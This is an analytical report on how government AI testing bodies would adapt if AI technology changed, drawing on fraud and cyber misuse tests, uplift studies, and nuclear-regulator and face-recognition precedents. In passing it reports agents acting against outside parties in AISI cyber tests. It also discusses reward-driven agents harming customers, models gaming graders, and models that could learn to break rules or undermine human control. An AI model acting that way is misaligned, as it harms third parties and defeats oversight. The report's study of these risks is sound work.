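where each p is the chance of getting through one step after completing the earlier ones. In an invented example, a gang writes to employees at 1,000 companies, pretending to be the chief executive. One employee in five replies, and one in 20 of those sends money, so the gang gets ten payments. An AI system that made every employee reply could raise this to 50 at most, but one that persuaded everybody who replied to pay could raise it to 200. The second step therefore deserves the more careful test.

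AI could also increase N. If it made messages so easy to produce that the gang could approach 10,000 companies, the gang would get 100 payments without becoming more persuasive. Staff who tested only the quality of the messages would miss this.

### One fraud, two kinds of AI

AISI has gone through much of this procedure for fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. The staff used UK fraud law and past incidents to divide fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information on targets, faking identities or documents, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and scaling up. They also defined three types of criminal, from a lone person with few technical skills to an organised group. Police and policy experts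 checked the scenarios.

The staff then wrote 12 prompts for each scenario and type of criminal, two per stage. One version stated the criminal purpose, and another gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security. They ran the prompts on 14 language models and had another model grade the answers on a six-point scale.

On the scale for how usable the help was, 88.5% of the answers were refusals or generic information. Only 5.6% contained material a criminal could use immediately, though this rose to 22.5% for models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Innocently worded requests got more help than openly criminal ones. These results are reassuring about what an unsophisticated criminal could have learned from those models, but they don't show how many victims would have lost money, because the test measured only the information in the answers.

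Suppose the gang has a voice converter, a program that repeats one person's speech in another person's voice. The program neither takes in nor produces text. Suppose also that most attempts fail because employees want to hear the boss's voice before they pay.

| Line of the threat model | Language model | Voice converter | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and goal | A gang that wants money | The same | No |
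| Steps to the harm | The six stages above | The same | No |
| Step that stops most attempts | Employees want to hear the boss | The same at first, then perhaps the bank's checks | Perhaps |
| What AI changes | More and better messages | A stranger can sound like the boss | Yes |
| Test | Ask for help at each stage and grade the answers | Phone volunteers and count how many approve a pretend payment | Yes |

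The actor's motive is the part of a threat model that changes least with the kind of AI. The National Assessment Centre (2026), which analyses serious crime for the British government, says that money is the main motive of organised fraud groups and that they constantly try to reach more victims. Both would be true whatever software the groups used.

The third line is harder to predict. The converter removes the obstacle that stopped most attempts, so another becomes the main one, perhaps a bank that freezes the payment before the gang can withdraw it. Staff would have to work through the threat model again to identify it. An experienced fraud investigator could probably do this faster than an AI specialist.

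AISI's prompts and grading scale would be useless for the converter, so it would need new tests, but it could keep the scenarios and the list of stages. It has also prepared for AI that produces more than text. Around the time it became the AI Security Institute, it was recruiting people to test whether agents and "multimodal" systems, which handle several kinds of media, could be used for crime.

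The other two kinds of change would affect the fraud tests less. Staff could use the same tests on a language model with new internals. If a model kept learning after release, the tests would also need to cover what criminals could teach it. A model that learned from thousands of attempted scams which messages got replies could become much more useful to a fraudster than it was when it was tested.

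### Measuring what people achieve

The test in the last row of the table is an uplift study if some callers use the converter and others don't. Such a study compares people's results, so it can work with any tool a person can use.

AISI commissioned a study on hacking from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues report that 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical skills, attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. About half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

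The models made little clear difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, which slowed them down.

The novices' 18-point gain could still be luck. With about 78 people in each half of the study and a success rate of around 50%, a gap of less than about 16 points could easily arise by chance. The novice groups were smaller, so an even larger gap between them could easily arise by chance. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful amount of help.

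RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, with simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. People in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot to help them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

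RAND could do this because neither the challenges nor the criteria for completing them were specific to chatbots. However, the second study tested the agent and didn't recruit a new group of novices. Its conclusion that novices could now do the same is plausible because the instructions were so simple, but some people might have trouble installing the agent or notice too late that it had stalled. The first study's results were out of date within a month of publication, although its challenges were still useful.

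In biology, too, results depend heavily on the choice of task. AISI found that non-experts with leading models had much better odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little experience spent eight weeks on five practical laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference of about one person.

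These findings are compatible, because writing down a procedure and carrying it out are different steps. But they suggest different things about the danger, and the laboratory evidence is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* mentions internal AISI studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Staff need someone who knows whether amateurs usually fail at writing a procedure or at carrying it out to interpret these results.

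*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. A tool could make people worse at a task, for instance by giving them confidence in a wrong answer.

Some practical details would change with the kind of AI. A novice can ask a chatbot for help but wouldn't know what coordinates to give RFdiffusion, a protein-design model. A harmless uplift study of RFdiffusion might therefore recruit trained biologists, give half the model and half older software, and count how many in each group made a protein that bound to its target. The threat model would also have to assume an actor with training.

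If the system kept learning after release, a trial as long as RAND's would mix results from several versions, as would a long automated test. Researchers could either compare participants only with others from the same week or test a frozen copy, which would no longer match the system the public used.

### What subject experts contribute

To find the step that stops most attempts at misuse, staff need to know how fraudsters get paid, how laboratory work goes wrong and how companies notice an intruder. Prompting and coding skills are of limited help with this. These facts don't depend on how an AI system works, so expertise in cyber, chemistry and biology is among the most durable knowledge in the offices.

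A new kind of AI could even make this knowledge more valuable. A language-model specialist can check a chatbot's chemistry against a reference text or a stronger model, but cannot check a newly designed protein this way. CAISI's Chem/Bio team, which already covers biomolecular design, would be a natural place to start. Expertise is narrow, though, and a specialist in viruses may know little about designing enzymes.

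Cyber experts would also still be useful. Sperisen and colleagues argue that AI agents are close to the limit of what can be measured by having them attack a passive network, so future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. People who have defended real networks could help design such tests for any attacker. But some of their instincts come from dealing with human intruders, who get tired and tend to use familiar tools, and an agent trained purely by trial and error might do neither.

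Expert knowledge is least reliable when AI opens up a new route to the harm. Like most threat models, AISI's six stages of fraud are based partly on past incidents. If an AI system found a way to steal money that no criminal had tried, those incidents wouldn't show it. Experts could still work backwards from what the thief would need in the end, such as a way to withdraw the money.

### When nobody intends the harm

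A shop might train an agent by trial and error to set prices and arrange its website, and reward it for revenue. The agent doesn't read or write. It might learn to hide the button for cancelling a subscription because that increases sales. Customers would lose money much as they do in a fraud, but nobody would have planned to cheat them.

The usual threat model starts by naming a criminal, but in this case there isn't one. Staff could name the agent instead, but they would have to infer its goal from the reward, and they couldn't interview people who had caught similar agents before. A sensible test would be to run the agent in a simulated shop and look for profitable behaviour that the owner wouldn't approve of, whereas a chatbot test would involve asking for help with a crime.

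Something similar has already happened with language models. AISI found that agents acted against outside people and organisations in ten of 122 runs of its cyber tests, though no malicious user had asked them to. The conditions were unusually permissive, with some safety filters switched off, so the rate of about 8% is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But a threat model that started from a malicious user would not have covered this danger.

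Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to Parliament in 2025 that risks might come from models themselves as well as from people who misused them. For the first kind of risk, it helps to divide the threat model into means (what the system can do), opportunity (what it can reach, such as the internet or a bank account) and motive. Staff could examine means and opportunity in much the same way for any AI. The House of Lords Library writes in its briefing on loss of control that the effects would depend on a system's powers as well as its objectives.

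Analysing motive depends far more on the technology. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, then learn from further training what earns a good grade. Testers who study these models know this, so they can look for imitated human behaviour, such as flattery, and for attempts to please the grader. The shop's agent would have only the second tendency. A protein-design model has no motive in any useful sense, so staff could drop this part of the analysis and concentrate on its users.

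Staff could also be too pessimistic about a new design. LeCun argues that the systems he wants to build would be easier to control because developers would give them explicit objectives and limits. Nobody has shown that this works in a system as capable as today's best language models, but testers would be wrong to assume that a system built this way has the same failings as a chatbot.

Even for language models, knowledge of motive is unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss of control is very young. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. Staff would therefore have little reliable knowledge of this kind to lose if the technology changed.

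If a system kept learning after release, its motive could change too. An agent might behave well for months, then learn to break a rule because doing so led to a better result. Its developer could no longer fully describe its training, because part of it would have happened on customers' computers.

### Getting access and reporting flaws

Staff also need judgment to deal with companies. AISI and CAISI can test unreleased models only if the companies agree, so staff have to negotiate what they will receive, how long they can test it and what they may publish.

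These arrangements changed several times in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with technology. In June OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In September the White House asked companies to hold new models back from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. A negotiator's knowledge of when and how companies release models can therefore go out of date almost as fast as knowledge of a particular jailbreak.

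A system that kept learning after release would disrupt the testing arrangements more fundamentally, because they are built around a release date. Staff currently ask for a model a few weeks before customers get it. If the system changed every day, they would need continuous access and an agreement about which changes were large enough to justify another test. Companies might resist that more than they resist a single test.

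Reporting flaws also depends on the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and a UK government factsheet says developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Computer security experts have followed similar practices for decades. They tell the maker about a flaw privately, give enough detail to reproduce it, and allow time for a fix before telling the public.

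The practice of reporting flaws would carry over to any AI whose maker could repair it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block a new jailbreak for every user at once. But if thousands of laboratories have downloaded a protein model, its maker can't change their copies. Staff would then have to decide whether a report would help the people who could reduce the danger more than it would help those who might exploit the flaw.

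### Telling ministers what is uncertain

The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is a good example of the judgment involved. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote it on 29 November. Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs the next day, and Liam Byrne, one of its members, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

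The first passage says that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, but that how far this will go is highly uncertain. In the second, the directors give their view, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

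The directors separated what they had evidence for from what they feared, and still gave a clear warning. A vaguer letter would have been easier to defend later but of little use to a prime minister. Burnham made the letter public and set out four principles for international talks, including human control of AI and independent checks on developers. The letter wasn't the only cause, as Burnham told the committee that AI companies and other leaders had raised similar concerns.

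Much of the evidence for a warning like this comes from language models, but knowing how to write it, whom to tell and how quickly would apply to any AI, or to an epidemic. Burnham couldn't check the directors' claims himself, so he had to rely on the institute's reputation within government.

That reputation could become a problem if the technology changed, because ministers would probably keep trusting the same staff even if those staff knew much less about the new systems. A result that would justify a confident statement about a language model might justify only a guess about an agent with no text channel. Staff would have to tell ministers that their own expertise had become less reliable, which is awkward for an office that depends on being the government's expert.

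### Building an enforcement case

Companies can challenge the AI Office's decisions in court, so persuading a minister is not enough. The European Commission expects the Office's technology specialists to work in case teams with lawyers and policy experts, and sometimes to investigate jointly with member states.

If the office suspected that a company had understated a model's hacking ability, the team would have to identify the legal duty, request the company's records, run or commission a test, preserve the results so that another expert could check them, and consider the company's reply. The test would depend on the kind of AI, but most of the other work would be similar in a case about a dangerous toy or a price-fixing cartel. The Commission therefore values experience in product supervision and competition cases, and wants its legal officers to have taken part in audits or investigations.

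For this office, the law may be more closely tied to language models than the staff's skills are. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess or video games doesn't qualify, however much computing power its developer used to train it.

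A capable agent with no text channel might therefore fall outside these rules, even if the case team knew how to investigate it. The guidelines are only indicative, and the Commission could revise them. A language model with new internals would still be covered. If a system kept learning after release, the team would need to prove what it could do on a particular date, so it would have to get a saved copy before the company overwrote it.

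### If the next AI comes from elsewhere

Government AI staff's current relationships are mostly with a few companies. If one of those companies built the next kind of AI, staff could call the people they already know there. Google DeepMind, for example, makes both language models and systems for biology, and the AI Security Institute has a research agreement with it.

A new company would be harder to deal with. The US institute took about ten months from its announcement to sign its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, even though both companies already wanted to be seen working with governments. A small group like the one Byrnes imagines might not want publicity, and governments might not know it had anything worth testing.

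Staff don't always need a developer's permission to test a system. AISI has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, and found that their hacking abilities were about four to seven months behind those of the leading closed models. AISI could also test a downloadable system of another kind, but it would get no advance warning and would have nobody to ask how the developers had trained the system, which is what staff most need to know to judge a system's own conduct.

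Staff would still know how to negotiate, keep secrets and write useful reports. But companies cooperate with AISI partly because its testers find flaws that the companies' own staff have missed, so a company with a new kind of AI would have less reason to share it with an office that had never tested anything like it.

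## How have government testers and regulators coped with a change of technology?

Other public bodies have already faced technology that their staff weren't trained on. When face recognition switched to neural networks in the 2010s, the testers at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, kept almost all of their method. The US nuclear regulator has found it much harder to prepare for reactors that don't use water as a coolant, and took nearly ten years to go from a strategy to its first permits for commercial plants of this kind. CAISI itself already tests two kinds of AI, and has advertised for different people to test each.

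### Face recognition at NIST

Police use face recognition to identify people in photographs. The program turns a photograph into a template, a small file of numbers describing the face, and compares it with the templates of everybody in a database. It returns a list of the most similar people, each with a score. Until about 2014, engineers largely decided what the numbers should describe, such as the texture of the skin around the eyes. Companies then switched to deep neural networks, which learn what distinguishes one face from another from large collections of labelled photographs.

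NIST has tested programs of this sort since 2002, so its staff already knew how to assemble photographs, run very large tests and calculate error rates. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, describe the procedure. A company sends NIST a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read, and which responds to a standard set of commands. NIST runs it on its own computers with police photographs that the company has never seen. The staff search for people who are in the database, using different photographs of them, and for people who aren't. They then calculate two error rates:

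miss rate = searches that fail to find the right person ÷ searches for people in the database

false alarm rate = searches that return somebody ÷ searches for people not in the database

The definition of a miss depends on the use. A detective searching a list of candidates needs the right person near the top. An office checking thousands of driving-licence applicants a day needs the program to ignore weak matches, so NIST also sets a minimum score that limits false alarms to one in 1,000 searches.

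In 2018 the team exactly repeated a test from Grother and Ngan's 2014 report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms*, using the same database of 1.6 million people.

| Type of miss | Best program, October 2013 | Best program, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person below the minimum score | 9.7% | 1.6% |

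In the test's roughly 50,000 searches for people in the database, the number of times the best program failed to rank the right person first fell from about 2,050 to about 115. Between 2010 and 2013, the leading company had reduced its misses by only about 30%. Patrick Grother told NIST's news service that the results showed a "wholesale uptake" of convolutional neural networks, a type commonly used for images.

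NIST's method still worked after the technology changed because staff can measure both error rates by counting a program's mistakes, without knowing how it recognises a face. They don't need to understand the templates, which are in a private format that differs between companies. Grother and Ngan worked on both reports, so the change evidently didn't require a new team.

The staff did have to make the test harder, because the best programs now made so few mistakes on the old one. They built a database of 12 million people from photographs that were more difficult to match. They also searched for 3.1 million people using photographs taken up to 18 years after the first. The best program failed to rank the right person first in 0.32% of searches after a gap of two years, and in 1.6% after 18 years. One competitor's failure rate rose from 2.1% to 15.4%. Every program NIST tried failed on identical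 twins, because a search for one twin almost always returned the other.

The weak point in NIST's testing was its timing. NIST didn't repeat the large mugshot test between 2013 and 2018, so for part of that period its published figures described obsolete programs. Some companies reduced their misses as much as fivefold between February and June 2018. In a 2019 follow-up, NIST called its reports "but a snapshot" of what the technology could do.

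Closed-box testing also measures only what testers think to check. NIST didn't publish its large study of differences between demographic groups until December 2019. The study found that many programs had false alarm rates that differed between groups, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Closed-box tests can't explain their results either. NIST's staff learned from the companies that neural networks had caused the improvement.

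This is the most encouraging precedent for a language model with new internals, because such a model would also take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output as before. But face recognition is easier to test. NIST didn't need anything like elicitation, because companies enter their programs to get the best possible score, and the programs don't refuse requests or behave differently when they detect a test.

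### The nuclear regulator

In 2016 the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were experts in reactors that use ordinary water to carry heat away from solid fuel. The last commercial American plant of any other type had closed in 1989, but companies were now designing reactors cooled by gas, liquid sodium or molten salt. In its strategy for these designs, the NRC (2016) said it could license one "today" if necessary. However, staff would have had to start from rules written for water-cooled reactors, waive the ones that didn't fit and add others case by case. The NRC aimed to be able to license the new designs efficiently by 2025.

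The claim that the NRC could already do the job was hard to check. The NRC and its predecessor had reviewed 20 projects for other types of reactor between 1951 and 2010, but the NRC had not licensed a commercial one since its creation in 1975. It could draw on old files, but few of its staff had recent experience with these reactors.

Some of the staff's instincts would also have led them to look for the wrong dangers. In a water-cooled reactor, the main danger is that the water escapes and the solid fuel overheats and melts. In some molten salt reactors, the fuel is already liquid because it is dissolved in the salt. A reviewer has to think more about whether the salt will corrode the pipes, what happens if air or moisture reaches it, and where the radioactive material would go after a leak.

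The NRC separated the knowledge that applies to every reactor from the knowledge that applies to one type. It expected staff to handle the general work without special training, and it bought courses on particular types. In 2017 it hired Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had run a small molten salt reactor from 1965 to 1969, to develop a 12-module course on such reactors, according to the NRC's *Non-Light Water Reactor Implementation Action Plan*. The modules covered earlier projects, current designs, and the technical and legal problems that reviewers should expect. About 90 NRC staff enrolled, including some from the legal and security offices. Oak Ridge taught the course in three two-day sessions, so even someone who attended all three would have had only six days of teaching. That is too little to settle a technical argument about a molten salt reactor, though it is enough to follow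 one.

According to the NRC's *Non-Light-Water Reactor Implementation Action Plan* for 2019, Argonne National Laboratory then taught courses on sodium-cooled and gas-cooled reactors. The NRC also created a division for advanced reactors, moved specialists into it, and planned to use small "core review teams". These teams would focus on the features most important to safety and hold more meetings with companies so as to send them fewer written questions.

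Tools took longer to prepare than courses. The NRC uses its own computer models to check a company's safety calculations, and it had built most of them for water-cooled reactors. In 2019 staff were still extending the fuel simulation program to handle fuel shaped as spheres and plates. Some of the measurements they needed didn't exist, including complete data on how molten salt corrodes metal.

The licensing record since then has been uneven:

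- In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up with a very small reactor that didn't use water as a coolant, because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents.
- In December 2023 it approved construction of Hermes, a salt-cooled test reactor that Kairos Power is building in Tennessee.
- In September 2024 it approved a university research reactor in Texas with fuel dissolved in molten salt.
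- In 2026 it issued three construction permits for advanced power plants.

The first of the 2026 permits went to TerraPower for a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming. The second was for a small boiling-water reactor in Tennessee, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The staff already knew boiling-water technology. In November the NRC (2026) issued the third, its first permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that the plant will have four reactors at a Dow site in Texas.

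The review of the boiling-water reactor took 14 months, and the review of the gas-cooled plant took about 18. The gap is surprisingly small given how much more the staff knew about water-cooled reactors. But it is weak evidence that they had caught up on gas-cooled ones, because in 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and that deadline may have limited how long the review took. Both reviews were also for construction permits, which are the easier stage. The companies still need operating licences, for which staff will have to judge the finished designs.

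Companies have long complained that the NRC's reviews are slow and expensive, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the agency was struggling to hire and keep the staff it needed. By contrast, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the agency had moved too fast on TerraPower's plant by leaving difficult safety questions for the operating licence. If Lyman is right, the recent permits make the staff look more expert than they are.

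The NRC is ahead of its own timetable. Its strategy was meant to help get at least two designs of the new reactor types ready for construction by the early 2030s, and TerraPower's and Dow's plants reached that point in 2026.

### CAISI's two biology posts

CAISI can't spend ten years preparing, and has dealt with a second kind of AI, biological models, by recruiting separately for it. Its job notice for a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* dates from May 2026. Its notice for someone to evaluate biological AI models is undated but refers to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

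| | Language-model post | Biological-model post |
|---|---|---|
| Systems to test | Language models "and other AI systems" | Biological language models, and tools that model or design molecules |
| Job family | Biology | Information technology |
| Education | A degree in biology, chemistry or a related subject, or equivalent courses plus experience | Doesn't count towards qualifying |
| General skills required | None listed | Attention to detail, customer service, oral communication, problem solving |
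| Specialist experience | Using biology or a related field to test the chemical and biological abilities of AI systems | Research on biological AI models, and building, adapting or testing them |
| Security knowledge | Judging whether a system's answers matter for national security | Understanding what biological AI models mean for national security |
| Typical technical work | Designing and running evaluations | Adapting models, choosing reference data, writing software, calculating uncertainty |
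| Work with others | Represent CAISI to other agencies, companies and universities | Work with specialists in biology, machine learning and policy |
| Keeping up with change | Advise CAISI's leaders on new benefits and risks | Adapt tests to new "architectures and modalities" |
| Security clearance | Must already have top-secret clearance | None listed |

CAISI wants a qualified biologist to test chatbots, but will accept someone without a biology degree to test models of biology. This makes sense given what each system produces. A chatbot gives advice in plain English, so anybody can operate it, and the hard part is knowing whether the advice would work in a laboratory. A molecule-design model is hard even to run properly, and its output is a sequence or a set of coordinates that the tester must compare with reliable data.

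Few candidates could do both jobs. A biologist who had spent two years writing questions for chatbots and grading the answers would meet the requirements for the first post but not the second, which calls for research experience with biological models. A researcher who had built a protein model would have that experience, but might lack the degree for the first post and would probably lack the clearance. The two posts overlap mainly in needing security knowledge and the ability to design a test and explain the results to non-specialists.

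Some of the differences, such as the four general skills, come from federal personnel rules rather than CAISI's view of the work. The specialist experience is better evidence of that view and suggests that CAISI sees testing biological models as a separate profession. Both notices use a fast hiring procedure for occupations where NIST has a severe shortage of candidates.

The notice is unusually explicit about the duty to keep up with new "architectures and modalities" (a modality is a type of data). But biological models vary so much that anyone testing them would soon have to do this anyway. The notice doesn't indicate how long a tester would need to learn an unfamiliar type of model.

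### Whose competence does a change destroy?

In 1986 the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson classified major technological changes by their effect on existing skills. Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005) quotes their definitions. A competence-destroying change requires "new skills, abilities and knowledge" to develop and make a product, while a competence-enhancing change builds on what people in the industry already know. Tushman and Anderson predicted that competence-destroying changes would help newcomers and competence-enhancing ones would strengthen established firms. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, their data on airlines, cement and minicomputers supported this, although the airlines hadn't been through a competence-destroying change.

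A change of technology can undermine the expertise of the people who make a product but not of the people who test it, as happened in face recognition. The Japanese company NEC had the best program in 2013. By June 2018 it had fallen far behind, and on photographs taken two years apart one of its programs missed about six times as many people as Microsoft's. NIST's testers kept using the same method. NEC regained the lead in the next round of tests. If another technology replaced language models, AI companies might likewise have to replace much of their expertise, while government testers kept most of theirs.

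The theory works better for individual skills than for whole offices. The nuclear case doesn't fit either category, because the new reactor types made some of the staff's knowledge of water and solid fuel irrelevant, but the staff still needed to know how to analyse risks, hold public hearings and apply the law. CAISI's two posts show a similar mixture, since both involve security knowledge but the technical experience differs.

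Rothaermel and Hill add that a firm can survive losing its technical edge if it has something else that the new technology requires. The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner, for instance, but lost the market to General Electric, which had a strong reputation with hospitals for quality and service. Government offices have similar advantages. NIST has more than 26 million police photographs that companies can't easily get, the NRC has the legal power to license reactors, and CAISI has access to classified information.

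Legal powers or unique data can also let an office keep issuing judgments after its staff have stopped understanding the technology, whereas a firm with outdated skills eventually loses its customers.

### When the parts look familiar

The nuclear staff could at least see that a molten salt reactor was new to them. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) examines changes that are harder to recognise, in which a product's parts stay much the same but work together differently. It distinguishes component knowledge, about the parts, from architectural knowledge, about how the parts affect one another. A company that makes ceiling fans knows a great deal about motors and blades, and a portable fan has both. But in a portable fan they are small and close together, so the company has to relearn how motor size, blade size and casing weight affect one another.

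While a design is stable, engineers have little reason to think about how the parts fit together. They divide into teams around the parts and learn which information they can safely ignore. Henderson and Clark call these habits "information filters". The filters save time while the design stays the same, but when it changes, they cause engineers to miss the evidence of the change.

Their main example is a chipmaking machine that shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. By 1973 Kasper Instruments was supplying about half the market for machines that pressed the mask against the wafer. The contact could damage the mask, so manufacturers began to offer machines that held it a tiny distance above the wafer. These had nearly the same parts, but the mechanism that set the gap, which had hardly affected performance before, now had to hold the mask exactly parallel to the wafer.

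Kasper made only slight changes to its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, it often blamed distortions from their wafer processing, which had caused most of the problems with its earlier machines. When Canon brought out a much better machine, a team at Kasper examined it and concluded that it was "merely a copy" of their own. They had missed the redesigned gap mechanism because they didn't consider it important. Kasper left the business in 1981. By 1986 Canon had made 67% of all sales of this type of machine and Kasper 8%.

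Kasper had other problems, including frequent changes of management, so the misjudgement wasn't the only reason it failed. But the industry went through four changes of this kind, and a newcomer took the lead each time. Another leading firm, GCA, also dismissed a rival machine as a copy, and that machine went on to overtake its own.

A government tester who judges a new AI system by criteria developed on older ones is in much the same position as Kasper's team. NIST avoided this mistake because its staff measured what the programs did instead of relying on an expert's opinion of how they were built. If Kasper had run both machines for a week and counted the usable wafers, it would probably have noticed Canon's advantage. But a test of only how fine the patterns were would have favoured the old design, because machines with a gap drew slightly coarser patterns, even though they spoiled fewer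 wafers.

The theory suggests that the nuclear regulator's most dangerous mistakes would involve parts that the new reactors share with the old ones. A water-cooled reactor has a strong, airtight building to contain radioactive material after an accident. The gas-cooled reactors in Texas will rely for this mainly on their fuel, tiny uranium grains that are each sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic. A reviewer trained on water-cooled plants might examine the building very carefully but not check closely enough how well the manufacturer seals the grains.

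The "biological language models" in CAISI's second notice could mislead a chatbot specialist in the same way. Many are transformers, like chatbots, but they process DNA or amino acid sequences. The specialist would know their components well, and might assume that a model good at predicting the next piece of a sequence is also good at designing something that works. CAISI has guarded against this by specifically asking for experience with biological models.

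In general-purpose AI, the loss of the text channel would be as obvious as the move to molten salt. Kasper's problem is more likely to arise when a company changes a model's internals or connects familiar models in a new way. Suppose an office has tested a model, and the company then releases a system in which 1,000 copies of it divide up a task and check one another's work. The office might treat this as a minor update because it knows the model and all its tools. But the copies together might finish an attack that one copy couldn't, and the earlier test would provide little evidence of whether they could.

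How an office divides its work could make this worse. GCA organised its engineers by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted. CAISI has separate teams for cyber and for chemistry and biology. If a system became dangerous by combining skills from both areas, for instance by breaking into a laboratory's computers to use its equipment, each team might find nothing alarming in its own results.

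Henderson and Clark also show why it matters whether staff know the reasons for their methods. In the 1970s a carmaker designed a bonnet in a new, thinner steel using its usual methods, and in tests the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why".

### Where the comparisons fail

The biggest difference is speed. The NRC held its first molten salt class five months after publishing its strategy, and its gas-cooled class more than two and a half years after. AISI compared the jailbreak resistance of two leading AI models released six months apart. At that rate, an AI office that took as long as the NRC did to hold its gas-cooled class would have missed about five generations of models.

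The NRC can also make companies wait. Nobody may build a commercial reactor in the United States without its permission, so if the staff don't understand a design, the company has to explain it or give up, as Oklo found. AISI and CAISI have no such power, and companies don't need the AI Office's approval before they release a model. If a new kind of AI arrived, the public could be using it before the testers understood it.

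An agency's size also affects how easily it can retrain its staff. The 90 or so NRC staff who enrolled in the molten salt course probably outnumber everyone at CAISI. A large agency can send dozens of people to a class while their colleagues keep up with the usual work, but sending two people away for a week would noticeably disrupt the work of a team of five.

The NRC could also learn from Oak Ridge, which had run a molten salt reactor half a century earlier and whose records survived. The developer of an entirely new kind of AI might be the only organisation that understood it, so staff would have to learn about the system from the company whose claims they were supposed to check. This is less of a problem for protein-design models, because university laboratories build many of the best ones and publish how they work.

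Some differences favour the AI offices. Reactor specialists can wait years for an experiment to show how a metal ages, while testers can run a small AI model thousands of times in an afternoon, in a sandbox where mistakes do little harm. The NRC's progress has also been slow partly because, for years, few companies had a design ready to submit for review.

The timing of the NRC's molten salt course may be its most useful example for an AI office. Oak Ridge taught the course about four years before Kairos applied to build its salt-cooled test reactor, when nobody knew which designs would succeed. AISI or CAISI could buy similar courses now on protein design and on agents trained by trial and error, because both kinds of system already exist. If they waited until a company announced a powerful new one, they might have only a few weeks before its release.

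## When a technology is replaced, do its specialists retrain or leave?

Courses would prepare an AI office for a new technology only if the people who took them stayed. When the methods used by Adobe Flash programmers and by researchers who worked on human language went out of date within a few years, most of these people seem to have learned new methods and kept working. Government testers could probably retrain too, but AISI hires many of its specialists for only two years at a time, so it could lose much of its team even if the technology stayed the same.

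### The Flash programmers

Flash was a set of tools for making games, animations and advertisements for websites. It took months or years to learn, and many who learned it called themselves Flash developers. On 29 April 2010, Steve Jobs announced that Apple would not support Flash on its phones and tablets. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The death of a technical skill*, examined what these developers did next. Most of the detail is in an earlier draft, Horton and Tambe (2020).

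The data came from an online labour market, where employers post short projects and freelancers bid for them. The site records hours and pay, and employers label each project with the skills it needs. Horton and Tambe matched 1,397 people who had done Flash work with 1,342 who hadn't but had similar pay, hours and experience on the site. They compared how the two groups fared after the announcement. Changes that affected all freelancers, such as the growth of the site, would show up in both groups, so any difference between them was probably due to Flash's decline.

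Between 2010 and 2015, the number of new Flash projects fell by more than 80%. But pay for Flash work didn't fall, and each project still attracted about as many applicants as before, because the supply of Flash developers shrank along with demand. Newcomers avoided Flash, and many existing specialists left it while there was still plenty of work. Departures from Flash peaked about five months after Apple's announcement.

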